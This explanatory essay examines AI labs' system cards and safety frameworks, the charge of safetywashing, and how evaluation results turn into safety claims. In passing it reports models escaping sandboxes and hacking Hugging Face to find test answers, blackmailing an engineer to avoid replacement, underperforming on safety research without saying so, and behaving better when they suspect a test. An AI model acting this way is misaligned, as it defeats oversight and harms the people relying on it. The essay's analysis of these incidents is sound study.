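# AI labs' safety documentation as marketing, and how audits, standards and liability could hold it to the evidence

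## What AI labs publish about safety, and who reads it

AI safety documentation consists of the reports and policies in which AI labs describe the dangers of their models and what they have done about those dangers. The labs are the companies that train the most capable models, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each lab writes its own documents and usually publishes the longest on the day it launches a new model. Outsiders who want to know whether that model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a company's network have to start from the lab's own account.

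Critics call much of AI labs' safety documentation marketing. A lab benefits when readers are reassured or impressed, so it may claim more than its evidence supports. Other people see the same documents as honest early work in a field whose researchers have not yet agreed how to measure the dangers they worry about. Readers need to know what the documents contain before they can judge between these views, or judge whether audits, reporting standards, disclosure laws or lawsuits would help.

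### Four kinds of document

The best-known safety document is the system card, a report that a lab publishes with a new model to describe the model's test results, risks and safeguards. Labs use different names and formats for it. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared eight such documents from four labs and found that Meta called its report a "Safety & Preparedness Report", while Google DeepMind split its case for Gemini 3 Pro across a short model card, a longer safety report and a supplement on methods.

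Each card relies on the lab's safety framework, its standing policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards each level requires. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first issued on September 19, 2023 and has revised many times since. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. A lab's other safety documents use the terms its framework defines, so when OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical", it is referring to a level in the Preparedness Framework.

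Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report that covers all its models, the ways they could cause a catastrophe, and the measures against each. The system card for the next model then records only what has changed since the report. Some risk reports are narrower. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) dealt with one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and one danger, that the model might itself act against its developers' intentions.

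Labs publish incident reports when something has gone wrong. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the agents had used unknown software flaws to escape their networks while looking for the answers to a test. Reports like this also affect labs' other safety documents. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models' own behavior would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing recent incident disclosures.

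### From model card to launch-day report

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed that every trained model should come with a "model card", a short document stating what the model was for, how its makers had tested it and what ethical concerns it raised. Hugging Face later built the idea into its platform. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 498 of the platform's 500 most-downloaded models had a card of some kind by January 2026.

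OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, did much to set the pattern for the leading labs. It relied on vivid examples of bad outputs and accounts of outside experts trying to provoke them. In it, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards were limited and in some cases brittle. In July 2023, seven American companies told the White House that they would publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety testing of significant new models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks. These pledges were voluntary, and they led to further documents. On a page headed *Voluntary commitments*, Anthropic describes, among other things, a channel through which staff can anonymously report breaches of its framework. Laws in California and the European Union now require some of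 the labs' safety documents.

The cards grew longer as the labs promised more. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4 was 124 pages long. Its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was 319 pages, and one long review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, admits to skipping over parts of it.

The purpose of the cards changed too. Mitchell's card described a model, but Samadi argues that a modern system card also justifies the decision to release one, and in practice serves as the lab's case that its testing and safeguards are sufficient. This justification raises the suspicion of marketing because the lab has already decided to launch by the time anyone reads it.

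### Inside one system card

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, and Mythos only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair opens with a four-page summary and then covers the parts below. Here, a measurement is a result from a stated test, and a safety claim is a statement that a reader could rely on, whether or not a test directly supports it.

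| Part (pages) | Example of a measurement | Example of a safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction (11–13) | None | Anthropic conducts due diligence on its training data |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations (14–44) | Scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks | Catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons is "low, but still not negligible" |
| Cyber (45–58) | Better results than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests | Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical "jailbreak", a way of defeating Fable's safeguards |
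| Safeguards and harmlessness (59–76) | Somewhat more bad answers to one-off harmful requests than recent Claude models gave | Safety instructions on the claude.ai site improve the handling of harmful requests |
| Agentic safety (77–89) | A version without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation | The result is inconclusive |
| Alignment assessment (90–138) | Workarounds of safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs | The model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal |
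| Model welfare (139–165) | Self-rated sentiment in line with other recent models | The model's welfare is broadly similar to that of its predecessors |
| Capabilities (166–205) | Better results than Mythos 5 on most benchmarks | None |

The two appear close together in the biology pages. Anthropic gave the model two long tasks on planning how to acquire a pathogen, and it passed 0.80, the mark Anthropic treats as notable, on both. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. In a third test, it had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, and it met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Biologists who worked through attack scenarios with its help gave it a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time.

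From these measurements, Anthropic concludes that the model may be able to give serious help to someone with a basic technical degree who wants to make a known weapon. It treats the model as if it had that ability and lists the protections it applies (software that screens requests as they arrive, payments to people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model). Anthropic says it believes these protections make the risk low. That is a judgment about the tests and protections taken together, not the result of any listed test, and Anthropic refers readers to its August risk report for the reasoning.

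The card includes plenty of unflattering information. Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors and may be harder to monitor. The company also says its own staff ran most of the tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with its conclusions, in seven numbered points. The third begins with the claim that Astra is "better aligned" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it keeps more closely to what its developers intend. The card supports this a few lines later with a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. The claim covers anything the model might do, but this evidence comes from one kind of task and one way of flagging. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of this work, adding that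 an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Who reads them

Few people read 200 pages, and different readers look for different things. A business customer wants to know what the model will refuse and whether a hostile web page could hijack it. Such a customer learns from the September card that Fable 5.1 will go on blocking some harmless requests because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin. The company advertised about 55% fewer blocks for the next version, with equally robust safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and to a buyer that is both a product feature and a safety claim.

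The prospectus for a share sale is written for investors, but it overlaps with the safety documents. In the Reuters report *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in the 261-page main body of Anthropic's prospectus, against 48 pages describing the business. Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that it expects the market to reward trustworthy AI.

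Readers of safety documentation and investors do not always get the same emphasis. In its November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the framework's threshold for speeding up AI research, a doubling of the pace. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that, a day after the release, Anthropic updated its prospectus to tell investors that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a particular model and the other the company's outlook, but someone who read only the card would have missed the bigger news.

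Safety documents are part of a lab's reputation among recruits. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, joined the company in 2026 because of its reputation on safety, according to The State of AI, a news site summarizing a newspaper interview. This single secondhand account is weak evidence about hiring in general, but it shows how a reputation for candor can attract staff. Coxon also described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors are moving.

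Regulators can compare a card with the lab's legal duties, and Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for that purpose. Researchers and outside reviewers look for the rule connecting test results to the lab's decisions. Thezvi repeatedly complains that Anthropic reports rising scores on biological and hacking tests in the Mythos 5.2 card without making clear what score would have changed its mind.

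Journalists pass on a sentence or two from the cards to everybody else, and they don't always pick the flattering ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported in its headline that Astra is better at hiding, which OpenAI had disclosed as the fifth of its seven opening points. It is hard to see why OpenAI would have put that point near the top if the cards were only advertising.

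### Safetywashing, and three ways a claim can fail

The usual word for the suspicion is "safetywashing". *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the term by analogy with greenwashing, which means making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. Its opening example was an oil company that reportedly spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl argued that as AI safety attracted money and attention, more people would have a reason to present their projects as safer than they were. A commenter under the post remembered hearing the term among AI ethics researchers in 2018, so Scholl probably popularized it rather than coined it.

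Academics soon adopted the term. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied it to benchmarks, the standard tests labs use to compare models. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become generally more capable, so a lab can present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

From here on, safetywashing means presenting work or documents as evidence of safety when they do little to establish or improve it. It doesn't require lying. Scholl acknowledged that greenwashing often does some good and that some of the people behind it sincerely care. But people use the word loosely, for three faults that call for different remedies.

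False claims are the easiest kind to deal with once someone finds them, because the lab can publish a correction and a court can understand what went wrong. OpenAI, for example, launched Astra with wrong scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the test. It corrected the scores nineteen days later, and nothing suggests deceit.

A true claim can also mislead. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Help Net Security reported that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That drop may overstate the gain in safety, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and a model that suspects a test may behave better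 than it would at work. Anthropic published both findings and acknowledged that the second makes real-world behavior harder to predict, but the article's headline, which referred to "less sandbox-breaking behavior", gave only the first. Because the 3.1% figure is correct, helping people who see only the headline would take a rule about which facts must appear next to the figure, rather than a check of the figure itself.

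The third kind of claim is one that nobody outside the lab can check. Anthropic states that it conducts due diligence on its training data, but the data are proprietary. It also states that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no case of the model deliberately underperforming on a test, but readers cannot see the logs. Such claims may well be true, but a careless lab could make them in the same words as a careful one. Outsiders can gather evidence on them if they have access to the lab. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not doubled the pace of its research. Readers would have had only Anthropic's word for this if METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to the company, had not just published its own estimate of the speed-up inside Anthropic, which was about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a newer internal model, so it does not refute the card, but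 it gave thezvi grounds to dispute Anthropic's confidence, which the card alone could not have done.

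## Why a lab gains from a flattering safety document

A lab that has just tested a model knows far more about it than the people who read its safety documentation. Its staff have seen the failed runs, repeated tests and unexpected results, and the lab decides which of these to publish and how to describe them. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers have reason to present their systems favorably and may disclose selectively. They call this a general difficulty with disclosure. Economists have studied it for decades in sellers of cars, furnaces and restaurant meals, and some concluded that it should solve itself.

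### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a seller who can prove the quality of its goods at no cost will do so, even if no law requires it. VoxEU, a site where economists summarize their research, illustrates this with restaurant hygiene grades. A restaurant with an A will show it to customers. Diners who see no grade therefore assume a B or worse, so a restaurant with a B gains by showing its grade too, because otherwise diners might think it has a C.

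The same steps could work for AI labs. Suppose there are five labs whose models deserve safety grades of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 (invented figures). Buyers know the five grades but not which lab has which, and they assume any silent lab has the average grade of all the silent labs.

| Round | Grades of the silent labs | Grade buyers assume for a silent lab | Labs that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
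| 1 | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 6 | Those with 10 and 8 |
| 2 | 6, 4, 2 | 4 | The one with 6 |
| 3 | 4, 2 | 3 | The one with 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | None |

Eventually every lab except the worst has published its grade, and buyers can work out the worst lab's grade from the fact that it hasn't. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked for system cards, readers could trust what labs published and assume the worst about anything they left out.

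The theory often fails in practice. In their research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) noted that restaurants usually didn't show their inspection reports until regulators made them. The theory assumes that buyers can verify what a seller discloses, and Dranove and Jin list eight further assumptions. Several of these assumptions fail for AI labs, most obviously verification.

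A lab mostly grades its own safety. Outsiders often can't repeat its tests, because the lab may have run them on an unreleased version without safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that the results leading labs reported were often too vague to inform policy, and that the labs rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards. Readers need both results to tell how dangerous the released model is and how much danger would return if someone defeated its safeguards.

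Precise figures may make this worse. Dranove and Jin suggest that when a producer publishes numbers about its own quality, buyers may trust them because they infer that somebody could verify them. A score of 0.81 on a virology task, for example, looks like something an outsider could check.

Unraveling also depends on readers knowing what is missing. Diners know that every restaurant has a grade, so they can draw a conclusion from an empty window. People also notice when a lab releases a model with no safety report. When Meta did this with Llama 4, commentators asked what it was reluctant to reveal, according to the Chinese technology outlet LeiTech. But someone reading a 300-page system card has no list of the tests that the lab ran and left out.

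People tend to be too trusting even when they know that information is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which one participant, the sender, received a secret number representing a product's quality. The sender could reveal the number or withhold it, but could not lie. A second participant then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a high one.

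Senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones, although in theory they should reveal every number except the lowest. Many guessers were not suspicious enough when a sender withheld a number. Senders' beliefs about how guessers would react were accurate on average, so withholding bad numbers was a sensible choice.

Guessers did better after many rounds of being shown the true number once they had guessed, or after the researchers told them what share of senders kept quiet at each level of quality. Readers of system cards rarely get either kind of help. The experiment was also simpler than reading a system card, since it involved a single number, no lying and no doubt that the sender knew the answer. But people who read system cards for a living are presumably more suspicious than the participants were.

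Unlike the senders in the experiment, a lab may not know the answer. This uncertainty protects a careless lab, because readers can't distinguish a lab that is hiding a bad result from one that never got a result. It can also give a lab a reason not to investigate. Dranove and Jin describe research suggesting that a duty to disclose information may lead sellers to gather less of it when gathering it is expensive. A drug company, for instance, might run fewer studies of side effects. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) likewise warns that pressure on labs to publish how they govern their internal use of models could discourage them from examining that use closely.

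A lab can also have a good reason to omit information. The same paper distinguishes details of a lab's monitoring, which could help someone evade it, from a general account of how the lab trained the model to behave, which usually reveals no specific weakness. A lab can therefore cite security when it leaves out evidence of poor safeguards, and readers cannot tell whether that is the real reason.

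Hygiene grades also fit on a single scale, as the theory requires, but a model can become better at refusing dangerous requests while becoming less honest. The lab then decides which change to put at the top of the summary.

### When overstating pays

If readers can't infer the truth from silence, a lab's accuracy depends partly on what exaggeration would cost it. Let G be the extra profit from an overstated claim compared with an accurate one. Let p be the probability that someone exposes the overstatement, and L the loss to the lab if they do, including lost customers, fines and staff who leave. A company that cares only about money gains on average by overstating when

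G > p × L

Suppose an overstated claim brings a lab $200 million of extra business, exposure would cost it $1 billion, and the chance of exposure is 5%. The expected loss is 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million, so the lab comes out $150 million ahead on average. For that gain to disappear, the chance of exposure would have to rise to 20%, or the loss to $4 billion if the chance stayed at 5%.

Anyone who wants more accurate documents can try to raise p, for example by letting auditors see the evidence, or raise L through courts and customers. However, heavier penalties might also make labs publish less.

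The result of the inequality depends on how a safety claim fails. A false test score has a fairly high p, because somebody may rerun the test. A true but misleading figure has a low L, because the lab can point out that the number was right. If nobody outside the lab can check a claim, p is close to zero, and hardly any penalty is large enough to compensate. A lab that responded only to these incentives would seldom print a false number. It would rely on selected facts and statements about private data, so a search for factual errors in its documents would miss most of the problem.

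This incentive can matter even if nobody at the lab calculates the gain. Many people work on a system card, and they mostly choose between defensible wordings. "We found no critical weakness" and "we did not search long enough to rule one out" may both be fair descriptions of the same test. If everyone with a say in the launch prefers the first, the card will gradually become more reassuring, even if nobody decides to deceive.

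The inequality also leaves out conscience and fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Someone who believes that has a stronger reason than money to get the tests right, though the belief is a less direct reason to publish every result.

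A lab can also make the flattering claim true by spending money on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models whether this is profitable. One AI provider sells access to several competing businesses. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each business over the fee. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. If a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations, for example, the agency bears the cost and the provider does not.

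The provider still earns something from safety, because it can charge more for a safer model. But it captures only part of the benefit, so it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. It also assumes that the businesses know how much safety they are buying. If they couldn't tell, the provider would earn even less from real safety, while a convincing claim of safety would be worth as much as before.

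### Launches, rivals, customers and shareholders

Launch dates put pressure on the people who write safety documents. A worrying result in the last week of testing may mean more training, narrower access or a delay. Staff have to judge how worrying it is while colleagues prepare the announcement.

A lab that delays a release risks losing customers to its rivals. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* described the competition between the two labs in spring 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, calling it its "smartest and most intuitive" model. Anthropic raised paying programmers' weekly usage limits by 50% until mid-July, and OpenAI offered business customers two free months of its coding tool. The Next Web saw these offers as attempts to lock in developers before a decisive year.

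The labs themselves talk about the pressure from rivals. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that some developers carry on despite their fears because they feel "locked in a race" with others they trust less. Anthropic had used a similar argument in February, when it dropped its commitment to stop development unilaterally if it lacked certain protections. *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports the company's reasoning that if it alone stopped, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. That may be correct, but a lab that thinks falling behind would be dangerous also has a reason to conclude that its latest model is safe enough to release.

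Competition can also make a lab less interested in looking safe. After the February change, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). If she is right, a lab under enough pressure may publicly withdraw a promise, which is at least more honest than keeping it on paper and ignoring it.

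Customers also want reassurance. A bank that offers its clients an AI model has to justify the choice to its managers and regulators, and a long safety report helps it do so. Labs also cite their safety documents when somebody attacks their reputation. Anthropic answered Coxon that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Those documents describe Anthropic's own safeguards but can't show how they rank against those of other companies, which test and report differently.

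A stock market listing increases what a lab can gain from a reputation for safety. Before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in its initial public offering (IPO), Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* considered the possibility that investors would pay a premium for the company's approach to safety. The IPO took place on November 19, 2026, and raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. If a reputation for safety added 0.1% to that valuation, it would be worth $1.5 billion, over seven times the invented gain in the example above.

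A listing also increases the possible loss, L, because a scandal that took 1% off the share price would erase $15 billion of market value. Since both G and L grow, whether a listing makes a lab more careful depends on whether anyone can find the overstatement.

On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its models were safe (WPXI, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). He may well have meant it, but he did not say what would give the company that confidence, so shareholders can't tell whether it has kept the promise.

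OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company will delay its own share offering until 2027, citing safety, according to the International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says He's Been 'Sounding the Alarm' on AI*. Because a delay is costly, it is better evidence of sincerity than a sentence in a report, although companies postpone share sales for many reasons.

### The statement against Anthropic

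On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a short text called the MisAnthropic Statement. "Anthropic is not a safe AI company," its signatories declared, as quoted in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They said that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, "yet races to build it first". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, they also accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly backing away from earlier commitments, a charge of safetywashing against the whole company.

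Part of the case rests on what Anthropic told investors in a filing with the US securities regulator. Mint reports that the filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed the statement, said that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public and boast of self-improvement to investors in private. The two messages do differ, but the second was hardly private, since it was in the filing.

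The other main charges were that Anthropic had weakened its commitments in February and lobbied for rules that suited it. Exame's account includes some points in the company's favor. Under the revised policy, Anthropic will consider a delay if it is ahead of its rivals and judges that continuing would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. It also promised public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder, denied that the change was a U-turn.

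The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic resisted SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. In 2025 it publicly supported SB 53, a California law on transparency about safety practices. The center argues that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans.

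The list of signatories was unusually broad. It began with at least 80 names and soon passed 1,000. They include Tegmark, who wants to slow AI down; Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants to speed it up; and Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics. They are hard to dismiss as one faction, but Exame notes that some have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, cofounded xAI, a competitor. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has criticized Anthropic, found the text too strong. The text contains no test of any model, so the signatures are evidence that many well-informed people distrust Anthropic's promises, but not that any particular figure in its system cards is wrong.

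The listing went ahead the next day and broke the record for an IPO. This is weak evidence that accusations of safetywashing do a company little harm, because the statement came too late for many investors to change their plans and concerned a policy change that Anthropic had announced nine months earlier. Proof that a safety claim was false might have had a much greater effect.

The organizers' remarks about who stayed silent bear more directly on p, the chance of exposure. The Center for AI Safety argues that safety organizations rarely criticize Anthropic because they have close ties to its leaders and fear losing money or career opportunities. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that some organizations, which he did not name, agreed with the statement in private but would not sign it. This is an opponent's account, but if it is even partly true, some of the people best able to spot an overstatement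 have a reason to say nothing.

### Candor or advertising

Labs also publish many unflattering findings. In 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and it often tried to blackmail him. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. By contrast, Dranove and Jin point out that all cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even those whose cigarettes were less harmful, because the news would hurt the whole industry.

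The simplest explanation is that the labs are being candid and accept that candor can hurt them. When four advocacy groups sued five AI companies on November 12, 2026, they quoted leading figures at all five about the dangers of AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors* reports that Anthropic also had to warn investors about behavior "resembling blackmail".

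Critics suspect a commercial motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Clark was trying to frighten the government into rules that would favor his company. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. After years of judging corporate spin, he thought Clark and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "aren't faking it".

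LeiTech argues instead that describing a model's dangers helps convince people that it is capable. A story about an AI that blackmails people spreads further than a ten-point gain on a benchmark. When OpenAI reports that testers spent more than 1,000 hours on conversations about biological hazards, customers may also conclude that the model is powerful enough to need such testing. LeiTech compares safety reports to AnTuTu, a test of phone performance that some manufacturers learned to game. It adds that labs write at length about dramatic dangers but say little about ordinary ones, such as scammers who clone a grandchild's voice.

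Some of this evidence fits honest reporting as well as marketing. The labs publish their reports at product launches, which LeiTech treats as a sign of marketing, but they had promised in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, so an honest lab would publish at about the same time. Risk ratings may rise with each model because the models are becoming more dangerous. Even sincere warnings could benefit a lab. Albergotti quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried but argues that the company still benefits from presenting safety as a problem and makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

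The kind of bad news a lab discloses is more informative. A high score on a hacking test can both alarm the public and impress a buyer. A misconfigured test gives a lab much less to boast about, as does Anthropic's admission that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure. The blackmail test is somewhere in between, because it made Claude look cunning but few companies want a cunning assistant reading their email.

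A disclosure is also better evidence of candor if the lab could have kept quiet. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but only days after Hugging Face announced the attack, while Anthropic reported intrusions it had found by searching its own records. Anthropic's disclosure shows more candor, although it began the search only after OpenAI's case became public.

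Another test is whether a lab supports rules that would take away its choice of what to publish. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has attacked Anthropic's approach, saying "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe". Anthropic replied that Amodei wants a national transparency standard that would bind his own company too, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reports. That reply is stronger evidence if the standard would make Anthropic publish things it would rather withhold.

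The most useful evidence would come from inside the labs. Sales material that quoted frightening test results to customers would support the charge that labs publish these results as advertising. So would test records showing that a lab had published the dramatic failures and left out the dull ones. If the system card included the dull failures too, candor would be the better explanation. Outsiders can't check this from the card alone; they would need the full list of tests the lab ran.

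## How a test result becomes a safety claim, and where the link breaks

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together but made different safety claims about them. It said it couldn't rule out that Opus 4, the stronger model, would give serious help to someone with a basic technical degree who wanted to make a biological weapon, so it launched Opus 4 with extra protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It said Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" and released it without those protections.

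The claim about Sonnet 4 is typical of its kind, and Anthropic published enough in the models' joint system card for an outsider to follow it from start to finish. The company had to choose tests, get the model to perform as well as it could, decide what score would be worrying, choose protections and then write the claim. At each stage, an accurate result can be used to support a stronger claim than it justifies.

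### Choosing the test

No lab can hand its model to would-be terrorists and count the weapons, so it tests something nearby. Anthropic's most direct test was a planning trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Trials like this were rare: among seven companies covered in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic reported one. ("Uplift" is the extra help that a person gets from a model.)

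Labs rely more on sets of questions that a computer can grade. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that these made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They are easy to repeat and compare, but some measure skills that an attacker may not need. In ProtocolQA, for example, the model has to find an error that the test's makers inserted into a published lab procedure, but a real attacker could just read the correct version.

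Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such tests is a good sign that a model adds little danger, while a high score is ambiguous. But models now rarely get low scores. Many of the tests are "saturated", meaning that models do so well on them that the results are no longer very informative.

Two experiments published in February 2026 show how much the choice of test matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as 4.16 times as accurate, which appears to be a ratio of odds, since the two percentages give a ratio nearer 3.4.

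*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 novices who spent eight weeks in a real laboratory attempting tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 also had the leading AI models of the time. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group.

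A lab that cited the second experiment as evidence that AI does not help novices in the laboratory would be overstating the result. Only nine people finished, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range still included no benefit. The experiment also used models from summer 2025, which are far behind today's.

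### Getting the best out of the model

Once a lab has a test, it has to get the model's best performance on it, a step researchers call elicitation. This includes giving the model suitable tools, wording the task well and allowing enough attempts. If the lab does this badly, the model looks safer than it is.

Anthropic disclosed that Sonnet 4's score in the planning trial came from an earlier version of the model, which it said was probably less capable than the one it released. The company did not expect further testing to change its decision. It may well have been right, but its claim about the released model still relies on a score from a slightly different one.

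Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, collected worse examples in June 2025 in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. In one, Meta tested a model's hacking ability and concluded that the model was not dangerous. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model wasn't dangerous but objects that Meta's tests had not shown this.

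He also compared scores on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. The evaluator METR had already reported 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The two testers' scores for the same model therefore differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so some of the difference may come from the scoring, but it didn't explain how much.

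Even with the same model and tools, the way a lab counts attempts can change the result. If a model succeeds on a single attempt with probability *s*, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

A model that succeeds on 15% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 80% of the time. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, but later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

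A lab can honestly report either a model's average score or its best result from many attempts. Which is more informative depends on whether the user can recognize a success. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked, so it makes sense to count the best of many attempts. In biology, the user often can't tell which answer is right. On one set of unusual biology questions, Sonnet 4 averaged 0.37, but would have scored 0.74 if Anthropic had taken its best answer out of 30. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right. That seems fair, and Anthropic published both figures.

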